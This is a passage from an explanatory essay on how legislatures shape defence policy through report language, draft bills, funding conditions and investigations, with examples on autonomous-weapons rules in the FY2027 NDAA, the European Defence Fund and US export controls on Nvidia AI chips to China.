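A committee that drafts laws can also question a department through its reports on bills. When the House or Senate Armed Services Committee finishes its version of the annual defence bill, the NDAA, it publishes a report that explains the bill and gives the Pentagon instructions that aren't in it, such as directing an office to brief members on how it tests target-recognition software. These instructions, known as report language, never become law because the chamber votes on the bill and the president signs it, but neither step applies to the report.

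Some report language is only advice. Nextgov's *NDAA includes directive for DOD to prioritize use of AI* (2025) quotes two items from the House committee's report for fiscal year 2026. The first "strongly encourages" the Air Force secretary to prioritise research on AI tools that could identify personnel at risk. The second directs the Defense Department to brief members on suicide prevention by 1 February 2026 and lists the data the committee wants. An official could ignore the first without anyone noticing. The second sets a deadline, a recipient and required contents, so the committee can at least see if the department fails to respond.

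The committees produce a lot of these directions. The chair's opening draft in the House Armed Services Committee, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark*, contained about 33 pages of "directive report language" after some 436 pages of bill text, according to its contents page. Members then propose more, and the committee bundles many of their requests into packages. One package, *FY27 TAL En Bloc 1*, included a request for a briefing on air-to-air munitions for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. A briefing is easy for colleagues to agree to because it requires nothing of them and commits the department to no particular policy.

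### From the report to an official's desk

In *Defense Management* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how the Pentagon handles requirements in defence acts and committee reports. The department's legislative affairs staff pick out each requirement, enter it in a tracking system with its citation and due date, and assign it to a part of the department, such as the Army or the policy staff. That part chooses a responsible office, which drafts the answer. Other offices review and sign it, and the department sends it to the committee. If the answer is late, officials may send an interim report.

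The legislative affairs staff said the first step took three to six months. An instruction with a 60-day deadline could therefore be overdue before anyone had formally assigned it. Many offices read the legislation themselves to save time, so two sets of officials do the same job.

### Why the instructions do not bind

Congress once gave itself a much stronger tool, the legislative veto. By the early 1980s, hundreds of laws let one chamber, both chambers or even a single committee cancel an executive decision without passing another law. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives used a veto in the immigration law to reverse that decision.

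The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, both chambers must pass a measure and send it to the president if it has the "purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties, and relations" of people outside the legislature. The one-chamber vote in *Chadha* did not meet that requirement, and a committee's vote would fall further short. A request for a briefing is constitutional because it changes nobody's legal duties.

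Justice Byron White, who dissented, thought the ruling left Congress with a "Hobson's choice" between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing its power to the agencies.

Ten years later, in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court settled the status of the reports themselves. From 1978 to 1985, the Indian Health Service had paid for clinical services for disabled Native American children out of a lump sum that Congress gave it each year for health care in general. After the service ended the programme, the justices ruled unanimously that an agency may decide how to spend a lump sum within the limits of the statute, and that what committees write in their reports about the money is not legally binding. They added that an agency that ignores congressional expectations may face "grave political consequences".

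President George W. Bush tried to turn this legal freedom into a general policy on earmarks, which are funds that members of Congress direct to a chosen place or recipient. He complained of members "slipping earmarks into committee reports that never come to a vote". In January 2008 he signed Executive Order 13457, which told agencies not to fund an earmark that appeared only in a report, unless a law required it or the project deserved the money on its merits. The Congressional Research Service's *Earmarks Executive Order* (2008) concluded that the order created no new law, since agencies were already free to refuse. The order also applied only to money, so it did not cover other requests in reports, such as one for a Pentagon briefing on AI.

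Congress can make report language binding by referring to it in a statute. In a 2007 spending law, for instance, it ordered the White House drug policy office to spend certain funds according to an earlier committee statement. Committees usually leave such details out of the law so that agencies can adjust when circumstances change.

### Why agencies still comply

Agencies want that flexibility too, and they have often accepted informal supervision in return for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005) describes how this practice continued after *Chadha*. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan objected to seven provisions that required agencies to get the appropriations committees' approval before acting. One arrangement of this kind let NASA exceed spending caps if the committees agreed. The House Appropriations Committee then threatened to remove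 both the approval requirement and NASA's permission to exceed the caps, which would have left NASA needing a new law each time it had to exceed one.

NASA's administrator, James Beggs, proposed that Congress move the caps from the law to the accompanying report, and that NASA promise in a letter not to exceed them without the committees' approval. The committees kept roughly the control they had before, and no court could object because the letter was not legally binding.

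The committees faced a stronger challenge over the Agency for International Development, which Congress allowed to move money between accounts if the appropriations committees approved in writing. In 1987 the White House budget director called the approval requirement unconstitutional, but he backed down when the House committee threatened to withdraw the agency's authority to move money. He repeated the objection the next year, and Congress withdrew the authority. A 1989 compromise restored it but required the agency to notify the committees and wait 15 days before moving money.

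The Pentagon has a similar understanding about moving money within an account. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee found that the Navy had shifted $584 million to start building five more Polaris submarines without asking. The committee's chair wanted prior approval for four kinds of change, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted two. By 2005 the department's rules also required it to seek the armed services committees' approval for some shifts.

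In all three cases the committee could take away something the agency needed. That threat is weaker when the committee asks for a study. The armed services committees write next year's defence bill, so an office with a programme to protect has reason not to annoy them, but they are unlikely to rewrite a law because a briefing on AI is three months late. Officials probably comply with small requests mostly because the work is routine and they would have to explain a refusal.

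### What became of the requests

A recent example began in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to cut staff and drop any work that no law required. Operational tests show whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, and autonomous weapons depend on them because software that chooses targets can fail in situations its designers did not foresee. The Senate committee filed its report for fiscal 2026 on 15 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, and in it asked GAO to review the reorganisation. GAO briefed the committees in May 2026 and delivered the final product on 30 June, nearly a year after the request, according to its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

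The review gave Congress information it would have struggled to get otherwise. Staff at the testing office told GAO (2026) they were worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. The reorganisation had also abolished the office's senior deputy posts, which had a standing similar to a two-star general's, and given the role to lower-ranking staff who supervised nobody. The director told GAO he was trying to create senior supervisory posts again, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

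Congress had also asked the testing office for its own account. The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations law, which is no more binding than a committee report, gave the office 60 days to explain how the reorganisation had affected testing. By May the deadline had passed and the office had sent nothing. GAO did what Congress asked because it works for Congress. No law required the testing office to answer, and it had fewer staff than before and perhaps little wish to describe the damage.

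By June 2026 the office was analysing its workforce and workload, which GAO attributed to a congressional inquiry. The effect was modest, and the review itself did not restore the staff.

Requests for briefings are harder to track. In July 2025 the House committee added amendments requiring briefings on steps to integrate AI across the department (Friedman, 2025, *House lawmakers take up FY-26 defense policy bill*). The Senate committee wanted the Pentagon to write guidance for its data and AI projects (Maher, 2025, *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI*). Officials usually brief members or their staff in private, so unless someone later mentions a briefing in public, outsiders can't tell whether it was late or whether anyone learned anything from it.

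The requests for fiscal 2027 are too new to judge. In *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, the House Armed Services Committee asks the department to explain in writing how it will set up a national institute for defence AI, in line with section 224 of the previous year's defence law. Checking on a statute seems a sensible use of a non-binding request. The committee filed its full report on the bill on 15 June 2026.

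In 2020 the Senate committee asked GAO to review how the Pentagon buys AI. A first report, in February 2022, described how the department was developing and acquiring AI for weapons. The second, in June 2023, found that the department had issued no general guidance on acquiring AI, though it planned to spend billions of dollars on the technology, according to Inside Defense. A later GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. The agencies agreed, but such basic advice suggests that the earlier findings had not produced a mature system for buying AI.

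The other request came from the House committee, which asked GAO in its fiscal 2022 report to examine the department's AI workforce. GAO worked on this from January 2022 to December 2023, according to DefenseScoop. FEDweek reported that GAO found the department had identified some of the occupations that do AI work but had not assigned responsibility for defining and identifying the whole workforce. Without knowing who counted as an AI specialist, the Pentagon could hardly plan how many to hire or train.

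These cases may make committee requests look more effective than they are, because GAO publishes its reviews and the Pentagon often does not publish its answers. Outsiders can therefore trace mostly the requests sent to GAO, which produces requested reports more reliably.

### How often the Pentagon answers on time

No good figure exists for how often the department's reports arrive on time. GAO found in 2022 that the department did not consistently track this, and that officials' interest in it varied with their leaders' priorities. About two-thirds of active requirements had no fixed due date because they depended on some other event. The tracking system could also record an on-time report as late, because staff sometimes took a long time to close completed entries.

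GAO told the Pentagon to set performance measures and collect the data, and the Pentagon agreed. According to GAO's web page for *Defense Management*, the Pentagon had sent no update on its efforts by February 2024.

The Pentagon normally has 30 days to comment on GAO's draft reports. According to GAO, it missed that deadline on 45 of 82 drafts between May and November 2024. This gives a rough indication of how promptly it prepares reports for committees, because although the work is different, both tasks require several offices to agree on a text.

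### Paper in place of policy

The obvious complaint is that committees ask for reports because they cannot agree on a policy. New reporting requirements for the Pentagon, counting both statutes and report language, rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020. Elizabeth Field, a GAO official who worked on the 2022 review, told Federal News Network that the department had raised concerns about the volume and congressional staff also had questions about it.

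A study can also delay a decision. If a committee directs the Pentagon to examine how it tests autonomous drones, officials can tell members for the next year that the study is in progress, and the department may buy the drones in the meantime. By June 2026 the Pentagon was boasting that it used AI to write reports for Congress, according to the news story *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). This could clear a backlog, but it would make the reports less useful for getting officials to work out what they think, which is one reason Congress asks for them.

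Defenders can answer that a request makes someone responsible. Before it arrives, three offices may each assume that another is handling the safety of an AI tool. Afterwards, one of them has an entry in a tracking system and a superior who must sign the response. In the four steps from a committee's action to a change in practice, a request reliably gets officials' attention but does little to change their decisions. Members can also quote the response when they draft the next bill.

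Both benefits are smaller in practice than they sound. Officials in one part of the department told GAO that they contested between a quarter and a half of the requirements assigned to them. Committee staff said they had no easy way to find earlier reports, which the Pentagon had mostly delivered on paper. A committee that cannot find a written commitment gains little from it and may ask for the same study again.

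Requests seem most useful when they are narrow and the committee already knows what it would do with the answer. One example is the Senate committee's request about the testing office, which named one reorganisation and assigned the review to GAO, an agency with no stake in the result. A request for a general briefing on integrating AI across the department has no obvious wrong answer, so officials can satisfy it by describing current projects.

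The arrangement also depends on trust, which has been scarce this year. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Madeline Field (2026) describes public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers, and interprets the House and Senate bills as an effort to check the department's power over policy. If an agency ignores a request in a report and someone on the committee notices, the committee may write the request into the next bill. NASA and the aid agency had reason to know this.

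## Draft laws and budgets as leverage

A committee can write a request into a bill without waiting for an agency to ignore it first. The draft binds nobody, but officials have to plan for the chance that it passes, so the committee gets some of the influence of a vote before its chamber holds one.

That weight depends on how likely a vote is. Most bills that a single senator introduces never reach the floor, and a department can safely ignore them. Congress finishes a defence bill every year, however, and the Senate Armed Services Committee calls its bill for fiscal 2027 the 66th. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists six defence bills that presidents have vetoed since the late 1970s, and Congress still enacted one in each of those years. A rule in the committee's opening text also has an advantage over one that a member proposes later, because it stays in unless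 somebody gets enough votes to remove it or trades something for its removal.

Committees can also attach conditions to money. About 20 sections of the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft have headings that indicate limits on funds, according to the text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). One would restrict the Air Force secretary's travel money until the committees receive a briefing on a project at Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre. Another would hold back funds until the Pentagon reports on and revises its faster process for buying software. The travel money is a tiny part of a defence budget of more than a trillion dollars, but restricting it gives the secretary, who can order the briefing, a reason to do so.

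The defence bill sets policy and authorises spending, while a separate appropriations law provides the money. In its draft for 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended almost exactly the total the president had requested, about $1.07 trillion, but sought to change how it would be spent. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists some $92 billion in additions to areas the committee considered critical, including munitions and drones.

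### What the Senate committee wrote

The Senate Armed Services Committee considered its draft in closed session, finished it on 10 June 2026 and approved it by 18 votes to 9. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the AI provisions as the committee's first attempt at this kind of regulation. The provisions are fairly permissive. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and Liang concludes that it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons.

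Much of the rest already exists in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own rule.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels" of it | Puts the phrase into law and adds "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Operator intervention | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Operators can supervise a weapon and can intervene or stop its attack |
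| Fail-safes | A weapon that cannot stay within its set limits must stop or ask an operator | A mechanism that allows manual control |
| Records of target selection | Traceable feedback to operators on the system's status | Keep the data and logic behind each selection |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an enemy that adapts | Similar criteria in law, with the operational testing office responsible |
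| Incidents | No shared repository | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear launch | No specific rule; separate policy keeps a person involved | No AI in any decision to launch or detonate |

The records and the repository are the clearest additions. Suppose a drone destroys a farm truck after mistaking it for a missile launcher. With a record of the target selection, investigators could see which features the software matched, its confidence score and what the operator's screen showed. Without that record, they would have to reconstruct the attack from witness accounts and debris.

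The repository would also cover mistakes that hurt nobody. If the drone selects the truck and the operator cancels the attack, there is no damage to investigate, but the software is just as faulty. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, had proposed such a repository in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. His bill would count any selection that went against the commander's intent, whether or not the weapon fired. It would model the reporting on aviation, where crews report near misses so that others can learn from them, and would let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

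Writing the directive's existing rules into law would also matter, even with the same wording, because officials would then need an act of Congress to change them. Congress had gone part of the way in the fiscal 2026 act, which the Institute for Law & AI notes contained a provision on waivers of the autonomous weapons policy. Under that provision, Congress would be told when officials set the policy aside, whereas the new draft would write some of the policy itself into law.

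Kelly's bill applies its design rules only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it requires supervision, a means of intervening and a fail-safe only "when appropriate given system design". A drone built to keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link cannot be supervised while the link is jammed. The Pentagon could argue that the duty to allow supervision does not apply to such drones, though these are the weapons that most worry people. The qualifications have a practical purpose, since a strict rule would prohibit many missiles already in service. But the final law's wording on this point will probably decide how much it restrains the Pentagon.

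The bill that supplied most of the committee's text has a different loophole. According to its summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), the bill would require a manual override until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". A weapon that met the threshold could operate without an override, and the summary does not identify who would decide when a weapon has met it. Reliability is also a poor substitute for an override, because a system that makes fewer mistakes than a human crew on average can still make one that an operator would have caught.

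The draft gives the testing job to the office that Hegseth cut in 2025.

### Keeping AI out of the launch decision

The draft would prohibit AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Three Democrats in Congress, Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Ken Buck, had sought a ban in April 2023. Their bill, which did not pass, would have denied money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, and for using such a system to select nuclear targets.

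Congress then adopted a weaker measure. The defence act for fiscal 2025 declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A statement of policy sets a direction but creates no offence and withholds no money. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, so the act mostly repeated the executive's position.

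A prohibition would go further, because a later president could not drop it by issuing a new review. It would still allow AI a large role, as Britain's nuclear commitment does. Software could, for instance, rank the targets for a retaliatory strike as long as a person ordered the launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not take up that part. The omission is important because a president with a few minutes to decide would probably rely heavily on the software's recommendation.

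### Where the text came from

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, introduced their bill on 8 June. Two days later, most of it was in the Armed Services Committee's draft. That is too little time to negotiate so much text, so members had presumably agreed on much of it before the bill was introduced. Introducing it separately let the two senators show that the idea was theirs.

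Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text and that the draft also uses substantial portions of a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. The draft's conditions cover supervision, intervention, fail-safes, information for operators, records and compliance with the law, and Kelly's bill lists the same six in the same order. The draft also takes the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" from Kelly's bill. The Coons-Reed bill supplied the instruction to maximise AI, the review process and the limits on domestic surveillance, which Liang considers less specific than those in other Democrats' bills.

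Some of Kelly's stronger proposals were more specific than anything the Pentagon has now. The director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that could pick and attack targets unsupervised before troops received it, and testers would first have to try to jam and deceive it. A significant software update would require new tests. The director would also have to publish testing standards within 18 months.

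Bloomberg Law's headline attributes the Senate provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Talks between them had broken down in early 2026 over limits Anthropic wanted on the military's use of its models, including for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Coons-Reed bill fits this explanation well. The senators' announcement, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), describes the bill as following Pentagon attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" that insisted on safeguards. It does not name Anthropic, but the bill's ban on using military AI to monitor people in the United States covers one of the uses Anthropic wanted to limit.

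The explanation fits the rules on weapons less well, since the phrase about human judgment dates from 2012 and the proposed nuclear ban from 2023. Kelly's bill has no rules on domestic surveillance or the treatment of AI companies. It would set up an office to prevent and respond to civilian harm, which suggests a link to the war with Iran. That war began in February with a strike on a school that killed well over a hundred people, and the US military used AI extensively in it to find targets. The Independent linked a bill by another Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, to the failed talks with Anthropic.

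The dispute probably explains why Reed and Coons wrote a bill that spring and why it covered surveillance. Without the dispute, members could still have drawn on the war and older proposals, but those proposals might not have received the attention that got them into the committee's opening text. President Trump's order to rewrite the directive cannot have prompted either bill. Kelly introduced his on 4 June, the day before the order, and Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported the Coons-Reed bill on the day of the order.

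### When the executive moves first

An executive that expects an unwelcome law can change its own policy before Congress votes. It then chooses the wording, keeps the right to change it again, and can tell wavering members that the law is no longer needed. The easiest approach is to claim that the policy already exists. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in weapons "that operate without human involvement", and the department maintained that it already met the standards in Slotkin's bill. If that is true, the department could comply with the law without changing its practices, which is an argument for passing it.

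Trump issued his order of 5 June while the House committee was finishing its own instruction to update the policy. The order told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which is close to the opposite of what most of the senators wanted, so it was not a concession to them. Officials knew a bill was coming, because the House committee had published its opening drafts on 26 May. The order may have been an attempt to settle the new policy while Congress was still arguing, since its 90-day deadline was far shorter than the time a defence bill takes. But officials may simply have wanted faster deployment.

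The Senate draft would limit what such a rewrite could do, but the Pentagon could still loosen any part of the directive that the law did not repeat, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never required a person to approve each attack. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) therefore slightly overstate the effect of Kelly's provision when they say, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that it would effectively override the order by preserving human involvement in decisions to kill.

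A new military command is a better candidate for early action. The Senate draft includes a section on a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would be responsible for training, doctrine and getting different forces' systems to work together. *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* (Inside Unmanned Systems) describes it as potentially the first new combatant command since 2019. On 30 September, when the bill was still far from passing, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone work (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

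The order of events is consistent with the committee having pushed the Pentagon, but three other explanations fit equally well. Pentagon officials may have suggested the command to the committee, as departments often do when they want legal backing. The committee and the Pentagon may have drawn the same lesson from the war in Ukraine, where drones dominate the fighting. Or Hegseth may have wanted to create a command of his own design before Congress could prescribe one. Internal planning papers from before June would help distinguish between these explanations. In any case, a new defence secretary can abolish a command created by a predecessor more easily than one created by law.

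### The House version and the bill's state in December 2026

The House Armed Services Committee would instead have the Pentagon revise its own policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that members wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to AI used for planning missions and selecting targets. This would fill a gap, because Directive 3000.09 is mainly about weapons, and software that lists targets for officers to approve is not a weapon, even if they approve hundreds of its suggestions a day. The weakness of this approach is that the Pentagon would write the new limits.

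Some House members wanted a much stricter law. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a July draft from Don Beyer's office, would require human oversight or approval of any decision to use an autonomous weapon for an intentionally lethal purpose. For five years, commanders would also have to check each target against a source not generated solely by AI. The draft has exceptions, including one for missile defence.

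None of this is law. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a much narrower margin than its committee's 44 to 12. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. Republican leaders had also arranged to attach a bill tightening voter identification rules, which Trump was demanding before he would sign any other legislation. Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes for the voting bill.

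Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill over the war, although they had written most of its AI rules. On 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed. Kelly had already voted against the draft in committee, citing its cost and the president's decision to go to war without Congress, although it contained Kelly's own provision. Control over AI weapons was one of many things members wanted from the bill, and for Democrats it mattered less than refusing to pay for a war they opposed.

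The majority leader's side tried again with a new motion on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A week later, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged members to include AI safeguards in the final act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In early December, Congress was still weighing what to put in the act, including tighter controls on chip exports, according to The Washington Sun.

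Since the late 1970s, defence acts have become law on average 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November, so a bill unfinished in early December is late but not unusual. This one must also pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or members will have to start again with a new bill. When time is short, negotiators from the two armed services committees usually agree on a single text privately and bring it to both chambers for a quick vote. The Senate committee's influence is greatest at that stage, because its members will take part in the negotiations and its AI rules are already among the proposals. Any rules in the final text will bind the Pentagon only once it becomes law.

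### The European Parliament and the Defence Fund

The European Parliament has much less say over defence than Congress does. The European Union's member governments decide foreign and defence policy, while Parliament can question them and offer its views. On 12 September 2018 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The resolution urged the governments to agree on a common position that would ensure meaningful human control over weapons' critical functions, and to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The governments did not have to do either. France and several others opposed a ban, and the resolution did not change their position.

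The European Defence Fund gave Parliament a better opportunity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the fund in June 2018 to pay for joint research and development of military equipment. Because its legal basis was industrial and research policy, the fund needed a regulation that both Parliament and the member governments had to pass. The Commission's proposal excluded only products that international law already prohibited. Parliament wanted the regulation to exclude autonomous weapons by name, and in the negotiations it could refuse to agree to the fund.

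The result is in Article 10 of Regulation 2021/697, which governs a fund of nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. The article bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when they carry out strikes against humans. The ban does not prevent funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

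Each part of that wording narrows the exclusion:

- The word "possibility" sets a low bar. A weapon with a supervised setting might qualify for money even if its users could switch the supervision off.
- The rule covers strikes against humans. A project to attack radars or empty vehicles on its own could still qualify, and the article leaves open how to treat a tank with a crew inside.
- Defensive countermeasures are allowed. A system that shoots down incoming drones without waiting for an operator should be eligible, which is where most governments would also want autonomy.
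- The exclusion applies to the fund's own money. A member state can develop the excluded weapon with its national budget, alone or with others.

The Commission screens proposals for ethical problems, starting from the applicants' own assessment. A company is unlikely to describe its own project as lacking any possibility of human control, so the rule may work mainly by discouraging such applications.

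The exclusion cannot be credited simply to the 2018 resolution, because Parliament had already taken a similar line that March, when it negotiated a smaller programme for the defence industry. In the resolution, Parliament announced that it was willing to do the same for the new fund, so governments knew what it would ask for when they next needed its vote. Governments ignored the resolution's call for a treaty, which shows the limits of influence alone. Parliament got the funding rule because it had formal power over that law, and the rule does not extend beyond it. The regulation covers spending until 2027, so supporters will have to win the exclusion again in whatever replaces the fund.

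### The Bundestag's vote on each contract

Germany gives a committee more direct control over weapons purchases. The defence ministry submits every purchase worth more than €25 million to the Budget Committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and does not sign the contract until the committee approves. This practice rests on the budget rules and on the ministry having accepted it for decades. In the US, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chadha* would stop Congress from giving one of its committees a binding vote of this kind.

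The Budget Committee's vote shaped a long argument over armed drones. In June 2018 it approved a lease of unarmed Heron TP drones from Israel for roughly €900 million. The governing parties had agreed that the Bundestag would examine the legal and ethical questions before the drones could be armed. The Defence Committee, which advises but does not release the money, held a public hearing in October 2020. That December the Social Democrats, the junior party in the coalition, withheld their support for arming them, and their defence spokesman resigned in protest. In April 2022, under a new coalition that had agreed to arm the drones, the Budget Committee approved 140 missiles for about €152 million.

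The hearings gave the Social Democrats arguments and a place to make them, but their votes caused the four-year delay, because the ministry and its Christian Democratic minister could not buy the missiles without those votes. Once the governing parties agreed, the committee's approval was close to a formality. Russia's invasion of Ukraine six weeks before the approval had removed most of the remaining reluctance.

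In February 2026 the Budget Committee approved first orders for loitering munitions, worth roughly half a billion euros, from two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. These drones circle over an area until they find a target, then destroy themselves by hitting it. The committee also limited how much more the ministry could spend under the agreements without returning to it. Such a limit has a more certain effect than a recommendation, because the ministry must explain how the weapons have performed before it can exceed the limit. The ministry still sets the rules for how soldiers may use the weapons, and sending armed forces on a mission abroad requires a mandate from the whole Bundestag.

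## Investigation by a committee that cannot write bills: AI chips and China

In January 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), usually called the China committee. It has spent years pressing the government to stop American AI chips from reaching China, though it cannot use bills or budgets as leverage. Its founding resolution bars it from acting on any bill. Its "sole authority" is to investigate China's economic, technological and security progress and to recommend policy. The *Rules of the Select Committee* provide for subpoenas, but American officials have not undertaken to answer the committee's reports. British ministers have made that commitment to select committees.

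This makes the China committee a good test of influence without formal authority, though an imperfect one because its members can still introduce bills under their own names. Chip exports suit this test because the main decisions have dates and apply to specific chips.

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. BIS introduced these controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, then designed the H20 for Chinese customers. The H20 fell below the limits because it calculates much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, but it moves data in and out of memory quickly, which matters a lot for running a finished AI model.

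### Letters, records and a report

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an AI model that rivalled some of the best American ones. On 29 January the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz. They told him that DeepSeek had made extensive use of Nvidia's H20 chip, and acknowledged that the chip was outside US export controls, so DeepSeek could have bought it legally (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). They asked the government to consider "placing an export control on Nvidia's H20 and chips of similar sophistication", as BusinessWorld's *Lawmakers urge Trump to consider new curbs on Nvidia chips* reported.

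The committee published its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on 16 April. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the Select Committee on the CCP said that DeepSeek sent American users' data to China over insecure networks and altered more than 85% of its answers on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. It linked DeepSeek's infrastructure to the Chinese companies ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile. It was more cautious about chips, citing reports that DeepSeek had used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained" by getting round the export controls. It also accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of ordering a chip designed to exploit a loophole. Designing a chip to stay within a legal limit is lawful, but it is a fair argument for changing the limit.

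The recommendations were fairly general. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the committee wanted stronger export controls, rewards for people who report violations, and closer Commerce Department monitoring of China's progress towards highly advanced AI. On the day of the report, the committee also wrote to Nvidia to ask about its sales to China and South-East Asia.

The Select Committee on the CCP later obtained records from Nvidia about the company's dealings with DeepSeek. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026, the committee used them to argue that Nvidia's support had let DeepSeek "dramatically improve" R1, its best-known model. Obtaining such records is the committee's most distinctive contribution, because they are harder to dismiss than press reports and the Commerce Department may not have seen them.

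### Four decisions on chips

| Executive decision | What the committee did | Result for the committee |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: requires a licence to sell the H20 to China | Asked on 29 January for a control on the H20 and similar chips | Asked first, in nearly the same terms |
| July 2025: agrees to license H20 sales | Objected on 18 July | Overruled |
| January 2026: starts to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Asked on 28 January for strict enforcement, even if it stopped all sales | Overruled |
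| November 2026: requires licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to a lot of computing power | Had asked Nvidia about sales in South-East Asia; welcomed the rule | Got a rule it liked, but others had pressed for it |

The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence for the H20, ten weeks after the committee's letter to Waltz. NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* put the potential cost to the company at $5.5 billion. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed in exchanging data with other chips, which is close to the committee's "chips of similar sophistication". This is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because any competent official would have covered similar chips to stop Nvidia selling almost the same chip under another name.

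Other explanations for the H20 restrictions are at least as good. President Trump had ordered a review of export controls on 20 January, and the committee was asking for the H20 to be considered in that review. Bloomberg reported on the day of the letter that officials were already discussing limits on the chip. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked for the same thing within a week, and DeepSeek's release had alarmed people in Washington independently of the committee. Nvidia was lobbying against restrictions. NPR reported in April that the White House had dropped its plan for a control after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, but any reprieve was very short.

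*DeepSeek Unmasked* cannot have caused the decision, because it came out a week later, and the committee mentioned in its announcement that the administration was already working to close the loophole. The January letter probably helped a little by giving officials who wanted the control a named chip and a request from both parties that they could cite in arguments with colleagues who wanted to protect Nvidia's sales.

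### Overruled twice

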